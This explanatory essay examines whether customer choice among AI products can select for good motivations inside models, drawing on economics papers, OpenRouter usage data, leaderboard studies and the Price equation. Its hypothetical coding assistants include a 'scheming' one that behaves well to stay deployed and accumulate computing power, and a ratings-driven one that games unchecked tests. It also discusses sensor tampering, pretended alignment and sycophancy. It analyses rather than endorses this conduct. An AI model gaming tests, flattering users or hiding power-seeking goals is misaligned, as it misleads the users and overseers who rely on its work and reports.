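# Whether market selection among AI products shapes the motivations inside the models

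## What it would mean for a market to select an AI's motivations

Customers choose among AI models by price, speed and how well each one does the work. Market selection is the process by which those choices make some AI products, and the methods behind them, more common and others rarer. It clearly affects what models can do, since a coding model that writes broken code loses its users. People disagree about whether it also affects their goals. If a product is useful only when its goals are close to what its users want, competition helps make AI safe without anyone having to look inside the model. But if a product with quite different goals can be just as useful, a model could outsell its competitors and still act against its users once circumstances change.

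### The commercial argument

The economist Robin Hanson set out the optimistic view in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, and law and competition to push them toward AIs that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want than rival products do. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the passage where he extends this to AIs' goals. He argues that the "values" implicit in an AI's actions are roughly those its makers and customers choose, and that everyday use keeps revealing them. In his view, makers and customers have good reason to keep testing because they suffer most of the consequences when a maker gets those values wrong.

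Tyler Cowen, also an economist, puts the idea in evolutionary terms in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). A model "reproduces" when a satisfied customer comes back for the next version, because the revenue pays for more of whatever pleased that customer. He judges the resulting pressures "relatively benign", with an exception for military buyers, who prize obedience; there he locates the danger in the people giving the orders. (Maarten Boudry, a philosopher, draws a related comparison with animal breeding in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).)

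Laid out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Customers drop models that serve them badly, and developers then abandon the methods that produced those models.
2. A model with bad goals serves its customers worse, in ways that show up in what customers measure.
3. So models with bad goals disappear, along with the methods that produce them.

A bad goal here means one that would lead the model to act against its users or other people in some situation it might plausibly meet. It is fairly safe to assume that customers tend to abandon bad service. Whether bad goals make measured service worse still needs testing, mainly because the measurements may miss the harm. The damage might come years later, affect someone other than the buyer, or occur in a part of the work that the buyer never inspects. In each case, the service looks fine when the customer decides whether to renew.

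Defenders of the argument concede some of this. Hanson grants that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, though he thinks such cases are rare. Cowen lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they like to hear, alongside usefulness among the traits that consumers' choices encourage, and he thinks both already show in the data. Sycophancy is a small but real counterexample to the premise, because it makes customers happier while serving them worse. The defensible version of the argument is therefore that the market favours goals whose visible results please buyers, and that those goals are usually good ones. How often a goal pleases buyers without being good is an empirical question.

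Hanson's version also relies on firms testing their own models. A developer that deliberately puts its model into odd situations may catch a bad goal that no customer would run into. Competition may well lead firms to run such tests, but then the tests detect the bad goal, rather than customers' choices.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 post on the difference between well-behaved products and safe superhuman systems, raises a more general objection. It notes in a footnote that getting a well-behaved product is a useful step toward many different ultimate goals and can easily conceal them. This applies to models as well as companies. If good service helps with nearly any long-term aim, it is weak evidence of which aim motivates it. This is a logical point and includes no estimate of how often models with hidden aims arise.

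### How close the goals have to be

Less would depend on the commercial argument if AI goals were going to end up close to human ones anyway. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives reasons to think they might. The essay lists gaps in the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk"), which holds that superhuman AI could permanently wreck humanity's future. Grace asks how far a model's goals will be from the human-like goals its developers train it to have, and calls this distance *d*. Humans differ in their values too, so *d* need not be zero for things to go tolerably well.

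She names two things that increase *d*. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the model learns an imperfect version of the target. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on its own. Leaving that second possibility aside, Grace finds it plausible that *d* is very small. Her optimism depends on this exclusion, because a system that pretends could have almost any goals, and this is the case in which an observer can learn least from good behaviour.

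Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that a "small" difference between a model's goal and human values can mean two very different things. Let $U(s)$ be how good a state of the world $s$ is by human lights, and $U'(s)$ how good it is by the model's goal. If $|U(s) - U'(s)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state, then behaviour that is optimal by $U'$ is nearly optimal by $U$, and the loss grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. They accept that such differences are harmless. They worry instead about a goal that matches human wishes in situations people can easily check but goes badly wrong elsewhere. Their example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that people believe all is well. This is a problem for the commercial argument, because the situations people can easily check are also the ones in which customers compare products.

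Grace also questions how strongly economic forces favour goal-directedness. She describes a range that runs from utility maximisers to "weak pseudo-agents". A utility maximiser always does whatever scores highest on a single consistent measure of outcomes. A weak pseudo-agent, such as a tidying robot that runs on a huge set of if-then rules, reliably helps bring about a result without searching for new ways to reach it. Buyers have a reason to want more goal-directedness because it lets them hand over an objective without supervising the work, but a relentless maximiser with a slightly wrong objective is hard to use without causing damage. She expects the market to favour a level in between, where the system achieves much of what users want without side effects that make it more trouble than it is worth.

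That level, she adds, is probably higher than would be best for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people. This conflicts with Hanson's claim that mistakes mostly hurt makers and customers. She also stresses that all these forces are finite and that nobody has established how strong they are. She is addressing people who expect economics to produce dangerous agents, but the point applies equally to people who expect it to remove them.

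Grace comes closest to the disputed premise when she discusses trust. She writes that slightly misaligned systems are less valuable because they do what the buyer wants less well. The commercial argument relies on the same mechanism, which should work whenever the misalignment affects the job itself. But she adds that people have no good way to verify whether a system is aligned, which makes even an aligned system harder to rely on. She offers both points as reasons employers might keep giving sensitive work to humans and simpler tools. The second point also limits how much selection the first can produce, because buyers can't reward aligned systems if they can't tell them from misaligned ones.

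### How training produces a model

Understanding where a goal could sit inside a model, and what could change it, requires a rough picture of how developers make models. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each run of the input through the network is a forward pass, which produces one token (a word or piece of a word). The network then runs again, with that token added to the input, to produce the next. Internal computation is what the weights calculate between the input and the output that customers receive.

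Nobody writes the weights by hand. Gradient descent, the training procedure that sets them, starts from an error score $L$ for the network's current output. It works out, for each weight $w_i$, how $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then adjusts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples.

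*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes as its standard case a model trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from raw data without human labels; a language model does so by predicting the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces an answer or takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and gradient descent makes highly rewarded actions more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's judgements of the answers. For code, the reward can be the number of automated tests that the program passes.

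A motivation here is an internal pattern that favours the actions the model expects to bring about some particular result. A model can be thought of as having many such patterns, each of which raises the probability of some actions and lowers that of others. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that favoured rewarded actions. The definition implies nothing about feelings and doesn't require a grand plan. A pattern that favours a closing bracket after every opening bracket would count, as would one that is active only when the model writes code. Describing a model's motivations is a way to predict what it will do, and the description can be accurate even if no single component of the network corresponds to the motivation.

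Several different internal computations would often earn the same score in training. A training procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Cotra (2021) illustrates this in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* with made-up objects called thneebs. Someone sees several red thneebs, all of one shape, and must then pick the thneeb from two new objects, one with only the right shape and one with only the right colour. Most people go by shape, but a neural network trained on the same examples would probably go by colour. Both rules fit every example perfectly, so once gradient descent has found the colour rule, switching to the shape rule would not improve the score. She extends the point to goals, arguing that training that rewards good work may produce a model that does good work for a reason its developers never intended.

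### Three coding assistants

Cotra illustrates that extension with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help, Sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term, and Schemers, who want control of the company for their own ends. The child can only watch how they act in a trial, where all three kinds can do well.

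A commercial version of the case makes the question about markets easier to handle. Suppose three companies each sell a coding assistant. Each costs $20 a month, answers a typical request in four seconds and passes 900 of the 1,000 problems on a standard test. Their motivations differ:

- The *task-driven* assistant aims to do what the user asks.
- The *ratings-driven* assistant aims to obtain high ratings.
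- The *scheming* assistant aims to stay deployed, that is, in use, because deployment serves a purpose of its own. Say the purpose is to have as much computing power as possible under its control ten years from now.

A developer asks each assistant to fix a program that fails one of its automated tests, and the fault turns out to lie in the test. If the developer is going to read the result closely, all three assistants report the faulty test. That is the helpful thing to do, it is also what earns a good rating, and it keeps the product in use. If the developer never looks, the ratings-driven assistant has a reason to write code that merely tricks the test into passing. The scheming assistant might do the same, or might go on behaving impeccably for years. (Researchers also sort motivations by how well each gets itself selected, which is a finer classification than these three types.)

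The example assumes equal scores, which a defender of the commercial argument would dispute. A scheming assistant might waste effort on its private purpose, or slip up often enough for users to notice, and so never reach 900 out of 1,000. Training might also hardly ever produce one. According to *Incentives and Selection*, a short forum post, such a system would have to learn the intended objective, hold different values, recognise that it is in training, work out how its behaviour affects what training does to those values, and care about the result beyond the current task. The post's author doubts that training selects for that combination. These objections concern how common scheming assistants would be and how much their motivation would hurt their performance. If one does arise and all three assistants perform equally well, a customer choosing on price, speed and test scores has no basis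 for preferring the task-driven one.

### Two places where selection could happen

*Incentives and Selection* also distinguishes economic incentives from the selection pressures on a system during its development, which arguments about AI goals often blur. For the coding assistants, the two are separate because customers choose among finished products, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights during development. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's claim that selection in machine learning acts on weights, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. That seems right as a description of training. Customers do choose among whole systems, though, and their choices affect training procedures indirectly, when a company decides what to repeat in its next model and what to drop.

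Market selection and training both work from behaviour, but training uses much more detailed information. A customer who cancels a subscription gives the company one fact about the whole product, usually without a reason, and the company has to guess which of the many things its assistant did that month was responsible. A training update uses the scores on particular outputs to compute a separate correction for each of billions of weights. The corrections depend on how the network arrived at its answer, so two networks that give the same answer and receive the same score can still change in different ways. This detail doesn't guarantee that training strengthens the intended computation. If the reward counts passing tests, gradient descent will strengthen whatever computation passed them, including trickery. But training does act directly on the internal computation, whereas customers can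 affect motivations only through differences that they can notice and care enough about to switch products.

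## What customers can observe and how strongly they respond

Most of the public evidence on how businesses choose among language models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Developers there pay by the token and can switch models with little technical effort, so if customers anywhere react sharply to differences between models, they should do so here. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model handles per day, which lets economists track switching. But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates its share of the market at just under 1%, and its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups.

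### Fast turnover

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter data with records of individual firms' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon. During 2025 the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the leading model typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same fast turnover in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which uses only OpenRouter data.

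Individual firms choose more narrowly. In any given month, more than half of the Azure customers used only one model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that firms try out alternatives without relying on them. Few firms, then, run two models side by side on the same work for long, and they would probably need to do so to notice subtle differences in the models' behavior.

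The turnover supports the safest premise of the commercial argument, that customers leave when something better comes along. But it also shortens the time in which a model's faults can reduce its sales. If a model leads for three months before its successor replaces it, harm that takes a year to surface can't affect that model's sales, and any penalty falls on the company's reputation instead.

Rival models also took fewer customers from each other than the turnover suggests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers moved to it from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Google's cheaper models and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 mostly seem to have added new use, with no visible drop for their competitors. Demirer and colleagues compared usage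 before and after each release, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so many companies can host it and compete on price. Open models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with the same score on a combined index of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but they still handle a minority of tokens. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly figures, open models' share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, although they write in their introduction that it stayed below 30% throughout.

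### Two very different elasticities

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that goes with a one percent change in price. Published estimates for language models range in size from almost zero to slightly above one, largely because they measure different choices.

The estimate above one comes from Demirer and colleagues, who looked at open models that several companies host at different prices. In simplified form, they estimated

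$$\log Q_{hmt} = \beta_1 \log p_{hmt} + \beta_2 \log \ell_{hmt} + \dots + \gamma_{mt} + \delta_{hm} + \varepsilon_{hmt}$$

Here $Q_{hmt}$ is the number of tokens that host $h$ processes with model $m$ on day $t$, $p$ is the price, and $\ell$ is the latency, meaning the wait before the first token arrives. The dots stand for how fast the service produces tokens and how long an input it accepts. The term $\gamma_{mt}$ accounts for everything that all hosts of a model share on a given day, $\delta_{hm}$ accounts for whatever stays constant about one host's offer of one model, and $\varepsilon_{hmt}$ is the unexplained remainder.

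The price coefficient $\beta_1$ was −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so a host that cut its price by 10% could expect about 11% more use. The latency coefficient was −0.13. Without adjusting for lasting differences between hosts, the coefficients were −1.08 for price and −0.31 for latency. Customers seem to care about waiting, but much less than about price. Some of the price sensitivity may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because many customers let the software pick the host, and it takes price into account.

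This is the most credible estimate available because it holds the model fixed, with every host running the same weights. That also means a developer who switches hosts to save money gets the same internal computation as before, so customers' choices in this setting can't favour one motivation over another, however strongly they respond to price.

The same design rules out estimating how customers respond to benchmark scores, because every host of a model offers the same score and $\gamma_{mt}$ absorbs it. Demirer and colleagues do report that, across models, a score one point higher on the index goes with a price about 3.9% higher, but this doesn't show how many customers the higher score wins. Usage data suggest that many customers don't need the best model. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 51 points on the index and those they used for translation averaged 32,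 while the top model scored above 70.

The near-zero estimate compares different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) plotted each model's usage on OpenRouter against its cost and drew a trendline, which was nearly flat. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07 in absolute value.

This relationship doesn't measure the effect of a price cut, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. That flattens the line even if every customer is watching the price closely. In the paper's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and got about one and a half times the use, but this doesn't mean Google could win customers by charging more. The paper's writers also have a commercial interest, since they work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter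 takes a percentage of what customers spend on models, and the paper advises developers to stay flexible and use many models, which is the service OpenRouter sells.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, explains why a better estimate is hard to get. Companies rarely change a model's list price after release, so only about 0.02% of the price variation in his data came from individual models changing price over time. He therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and estimated demand for the groups. He estimated an average elasticity of −0.78, but this depended on his assumption about how much demand lay outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption gave −1.10. He was more confident that open and closed models form partly separate markets, because a price change shifted demand toward products of the same kind about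 15 times as strongly as toward those of the other kind.

Only choices between different models could select on motivations, and little is known about how strongly price drives those choices. A weak response to price wouldn't count against the commercial argument. If customers aren't choosing on price, they must be choosing on something else, and what that is matters a lot.

### What buyers pay extra for

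Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Open models typically caught up with the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months, yet many customers stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimate that switching would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. They suggest several reasons why customers didn't switch, including the cost of changing systems, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't tell from their data which of these mattered.

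*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compares two closed models. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Developers on OpenRouter still used Claude more, although Gemini had been available for only a few weeks, at first with usage limits. Fradkin wonders whether Claude had better "vibes" for coding, or whether branding and close integration with coding tools kept customers from switching.

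Buyers seem to pay a large premium for something that benchmarks miss. Part of it may be that the model does what they meant, which would give the commercial argument some support. A developer who works with a coding assistant every day has a decent chance of noticing that it skips steps or claims to have run tests that it never ran. If bad motivations tend to show up in this way, customers could be selecting against them without thinking about motivations. But habit would produce the same premium, as would a workflow that someone built around one model and doesn't want to rebuild. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the most loyal groups of early users kept about 40% of their members after five months, and they attribute this to users building their systems around the first model that solved their problem.

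Blind comparisons remove the influence of brand and habit, so they show more clearly what people like in the answers themselves. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used these votes to estimate how much each feature of an answer adds to its appeal. In the preliminary results, users tended to favour models with high benchmark scores, which supports the idea that customers reward competence. Among models with the same score, they liked reasoning models less, apparently because these take longer to reply. They also preferred a positive tone and, for some kinds of request, bold text, tables and lists.

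More worryingly, Caoui found that users strongly disliked tentative answers. A model that expresses uncertainty will therefore tend to lose votes to one that sounds certain, even when certainty isn't justified. Honesty about uncertainty is one of the few traits close to motivation that users can see directly in an answer, and their votes seem to select against it.

### How noisy the rankings are

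Most buyers can't test dozens of models themselves, so many rely on public rankings. Chatbot Arena became the best known. It uses votes to score each model, and the larger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the higher-ranked one is to win a vote between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but much of their evidence comes from experiments that are easy to interpret.

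In the simplest of these, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them, even though a 17-point gap means the higher-scoring model wins only about 52% of votes against the other. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Private testing makes use of this noise. If a company submits $N$ versions and their measured scores are $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$, it can publish the maximum, and

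$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

whenever the scores vary at all. The two identical copies had error margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. On that basis, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 15 points too high through luck alone. The gain is larger when the versions really differ, because the company can then also pick the one that voters like most. Singh and colleagues simulated this case but report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

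Companies can also train models to score well on the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A 200-point gap in the ranking still separates a strong model from a weak one. But top models are often within a few dozen points of each other, so a difference in motivation that slightly lowered performance would be indistinguishable from noise.

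### Whether buyers know which model they got

Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can buy. A customer who pays for a named model may even receive a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this problem for buyers, who see only the text that comes back. A company that runs models for others can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or by quantising the named model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision.

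Some resellers appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports downgraded models and irregular pricing in an audit of ten commercial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Its audit of three of them found signs that some of their services ran a different model from the one advertised. Researchers are presumably more careful than the average customer, but some may have published results about the wrong model.

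Statistical tests for substitution have improved but still have clear limits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three tests on compressed versions of three small open models. None reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two of the models, Gemma and Mistral. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise concludes that an auditor's ability to detect reduced precision depends on the model and the questions asked. This may not matter much to a buyer, since a compressed copy that tests can't distinguish from the original probably does the job about as well.

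It is more serious when a seller diverts a fraction of requests to another model altogether. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this case. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ measures how unlikely the advertised model would have been to produce token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of $s_t$ if that model wrote the answer. Honest sellers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, so the auditor finds the temperature that brings the scores of all the answers together closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the seller if there are more than honest settings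 would normally produce.

The researchers tried this on simulated sellers that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the models and settings. Two earlier tests detected none under the same calibration. But the new test never detected one substitute, an older release of the same model served on the developer's own platform, when the auditor sent requests the way an ordinary user would. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. However, it requires the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for the closed models that handle most of the traffic.

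Better tests of this kind wouldn't reveal a model's motivations. Two coding assistants that companies trained separately will usually differ in their word choices, so if one were task-driven and the other scheming, a good test could probably tell them apart. But the auditor would learn only that the models are different, not which one to buy.

### Search, experience and credence attributes

Economists sort product attributes by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience attributes, which become clear only in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence attributes, which a buyer can't judge even after normal use unless they pay for more information. One of their examples is removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards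 whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never finds out whether the operation was necessary.

The price of a coding assistant is a search attribute. How well it handles a particular company's software is an experience attribute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) draws on the literature about experience goods to describe language-model services in general. Whether the assistant writes code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit two years later is much closer to a credence attribute, at least for a customer who doesn't pay for a security review.

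How to classify an assistant's motivation depends on how much it affects work that someone inspects. The ratings-driven assistant games a test when it expects nobody to check, and sooner or later it will do so on work that a customer does check. For that customer, its motivation is partly an experience attribute, and the market has some chance of punishing it. The scheming assistant could do every job exactly as the task-driven one would for as long as good service keeps it deployed. Its motivation is then fully a credence attribute, because ordinary use would never reveal it.

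Licences, second opinions, professional reputations and lawsuits help markets for credence goods function, but they work partly because the seller knows the truth. A surgeon can see whether an appendix was diseased, so the threat of losing a licence gives the surgeon a reason to be honest about it. An AI developer may not know what motivates its model, and a penalty for lying can't make the developer disclose information it doesn't have.

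Penalties and rewards can still give developers a reason to investigate. If an outside auditor could measure motivations reliably and publish the results, motivation would become something like a search attribute, which customers can check before buying, and they could choose on it as easily as on price. That would be market selection on motivation, but it would depend on the audit's accuracy, and customers' own experience would add little.

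### When misbehaviour becomes public

Sometimes customers can see a model behave badly. If many of them leave as a result, companies have a strong reason to prevent another incident, even if nobody can see what motivated the behavior.

Customers can make a company change course. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it within days after users protested. Caoui attributes the return to a lasting preference for GPT-4o's style, despite GPT-5's greater ability. Users were responding to a trait they met in every conversation. Their protest also favoured a model that had become notorious for flattery a few months earlier, after an update that OpenAI had to withdraw. The episode shows that customers can influence visible traits, but gives little reason to think that they use this influence against bad ones.

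A case from the same summer suggests that a scandal need not hurt a company's next product. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise of Hitler. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, according to Demirer and colleagues. They credit subsidised prices and partnerships with coding apps; one popular app offered the model for free. This is weak evidence about how much customers care, because the coding model was a different product with different users and might have done even better without the scandal.

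Warnings about hidden risks have not stopped the spread of Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the share of Chinese open models on OpenRouter grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Members of the US Congress have called Chinese models a security risk, and some buyers may well avoid them for the same reason, since Nagle and Yue list reluctance to use foreign models among the possible explanations for their puzzle. But these buyers are relying on a model's country of origin, which they can know, as a rough guide to what they can't observe. Country of origin doesn't help them distinguish between two models from the same country.

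None of the demand estimates above includes a measure of misbehaviour, so they don't show how many customers an incident drives away, which could be a large number. Economists could compare a model's daily usage before and after an incident, as Fradkin did for new releases, but new models arrive so often that it would be hard to separate their effect from the incident's. OpenRouter's data also leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and they may react quite differently from developers.

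Even a clear drop in usage after an incident would be hard to interpret as selection on motivations, because the customers who leave are reacting to behaviour that became public. If a rival's model has the same motivation but hasn't yet been in a situation that exposes it, the rival gains those customers.

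## How far choosing among products can move a hidden trait

If customers leave products with a bad motivation, even without knowing why, the average product improves. How much it improves depends on how closely sales track the motivation and on what companies do to their models between releases. Evolutionary biologists separate these two influences with the Price equation, which George Price worked out around 1970.

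### Selection among products and change within them

The biologist Steven Frank gives the equation in this form in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012):

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

For AI products, the symbols mean the following:

- $z_i$ is product $i$'s value on some trait. Here it will be the share of unchecked jobs in which a coding assistant games a test.
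- $\bar{z}$ is the market average of that trait, counting each product by its share of total use, $q_i$. $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the average from one generation of products to the next.
- $w_i$ is the product's growth factor, meaning its successor's use divided by its own. $\bar{w}$ is the average growth factor.
- $\Delta z_i$ is the successor's value on the trait minus the product's own. A product that stays on sale unchanged counts as its own successor, with $\Delta z_i = 0$.
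- $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is negative when products with more of the trait grow more slowly. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average. Both weight products by their share of use.

The equation follows from the definitions alone. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the new market that descends from product $i$, and $z_i'$ the successor's trait. Then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i' (z_i' - z_i)$$

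The first sum is the change that would have happened if only the market shares had moved. The second adds up the trait changes within each product line, weighted by the new shares. Substituting $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar{w}$ gives the covariance form.

The covariance part is selection among products. The other part covers everything else that could make a successor differ from its predecessor, in which Frank includes even lightning strikes. For AI products the main cause is retraining, so this part can reasonably be called "the retraining term".

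Take three products with equal market shares:

| Product | Rate of gaming tests | Growth factor | Successor's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The average growth factor is 1, so the selection term is

$$\frac{1.1 \times 0.1 + 1.0 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.3}{3} - 0.2 \approx -0.007$$

Customers' choices lower the average rate from 20% to about 19.3%. But each company's next round of training raises its product's rate by 5 percentage points, perhaps because the new reward counts passed tests. The retraining term is therefore +0.05, and the average rises to about 24.3%, worse than the original 20%.

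These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. For selection to cancel the retraining exactly, the growth factors would have to be 1.75, 1.0 and 0.25, so product C would lose three quarters of its use in one generation. If every customer moved to product A, the average would fall by 0.1, twice what retraining added, but that could happen only once because customers would then have no other product to choose. If the companies instead trained the habit down by 0.05, that one release would reduce it more than eight rounds of the selection in the table would.

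Some of the OpenRouter evidence suggests that the retraining term is often larger than the selection term. For example, most of the visible switchers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from its predecessor. Customers who move from a model to its successor add nothing to the selection term. Anthropic's training determined whether the new model had better or worse motivations than the old one.

Ancestry is harder to assign for AI models than for animals. When a company trains its model partly on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation, the new model has two ancestors. Frank's definitions allow for this by attributing a fraction of the new model to each ancestor. But a new company's product that wasn't built on anyone's earlier model has no ancestor, and the basic equation does not cover it.

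Some biologists object that the equation is an empty tautology. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that it predicts nothing on its own, since it only rearranges definitions, but he argues that it provides a general definition of selection. It also makes clear what selection needs. The covariance can be written as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $\beta$ is the change in growth that goes with one more unit of the trait, and $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ measures how much products differ on it. If either is zero, selection does nothing to the trait. In the example, $\beta$ is −1, which sounds like a strong response, but the variance is only about 0.0067.

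Gradient descent has a similar mathematical form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a general expression for one step of learning or selection:

$$\Delta \theta = M f + b + \xi$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of values that change, $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each value, $M$ rescales the step, $b$ is the change from other sources, and $\xi$ is random noise. The important difference between natural selection and gradient descent is where $f$ and $M$ come from. In natural selection, $f$ comes from comparing existing variants, and $M$ describes how those variants differ, so a population can't move in a direction in which its members don't vary. Gradient descent calculates the slope from a single network, so it can improve a weight even if no other network already has the better value.

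### Traits that move together

Customers' choices can also change a trait they never consider, if it is linked to one they do consider. Biologists call this a correlated response. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced a way to distinguish it from direct selection. As Svensson (2023) describes it in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, the method regresses fitness on several traits at once. The slope for each trait estimates the direct selection on it, with the other measured traits held constant.

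CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a supplement to an evolution textbook, describes an example from Galápagos finches. During a severe drought in 1977, the finches on one island ate the small seeds first, and most of the birds died as only large seeds remained. The survivors were larger than average on every trait researchers measured. A regression showed selection mainly for heavier bodies and deeper beaks, and no evidence of selection on beak length itself. Beaks may have become longer only because long beaks tend to come with deep beaks and heavy bodies.

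Suppose a buyer compares ten AI products and picks the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a hidden trait has correlation $\rho$ with the score, the chosen product's level of that trait will average $1.54\rho$ standard deviations from the trait's mean. The table applies this to products that game tests in 20% of unchecked jobs on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, as in the example with three products.

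| Correlation of score with gaming tests | Average shift in the hidden trait | Winner's average rate | Chance the winner is better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% | 50% |
| −0.05 | −0.08 standard deviations | 19.4% | 53% |
| −0.8 | −1.23 standard deviations | 10% | 95% |

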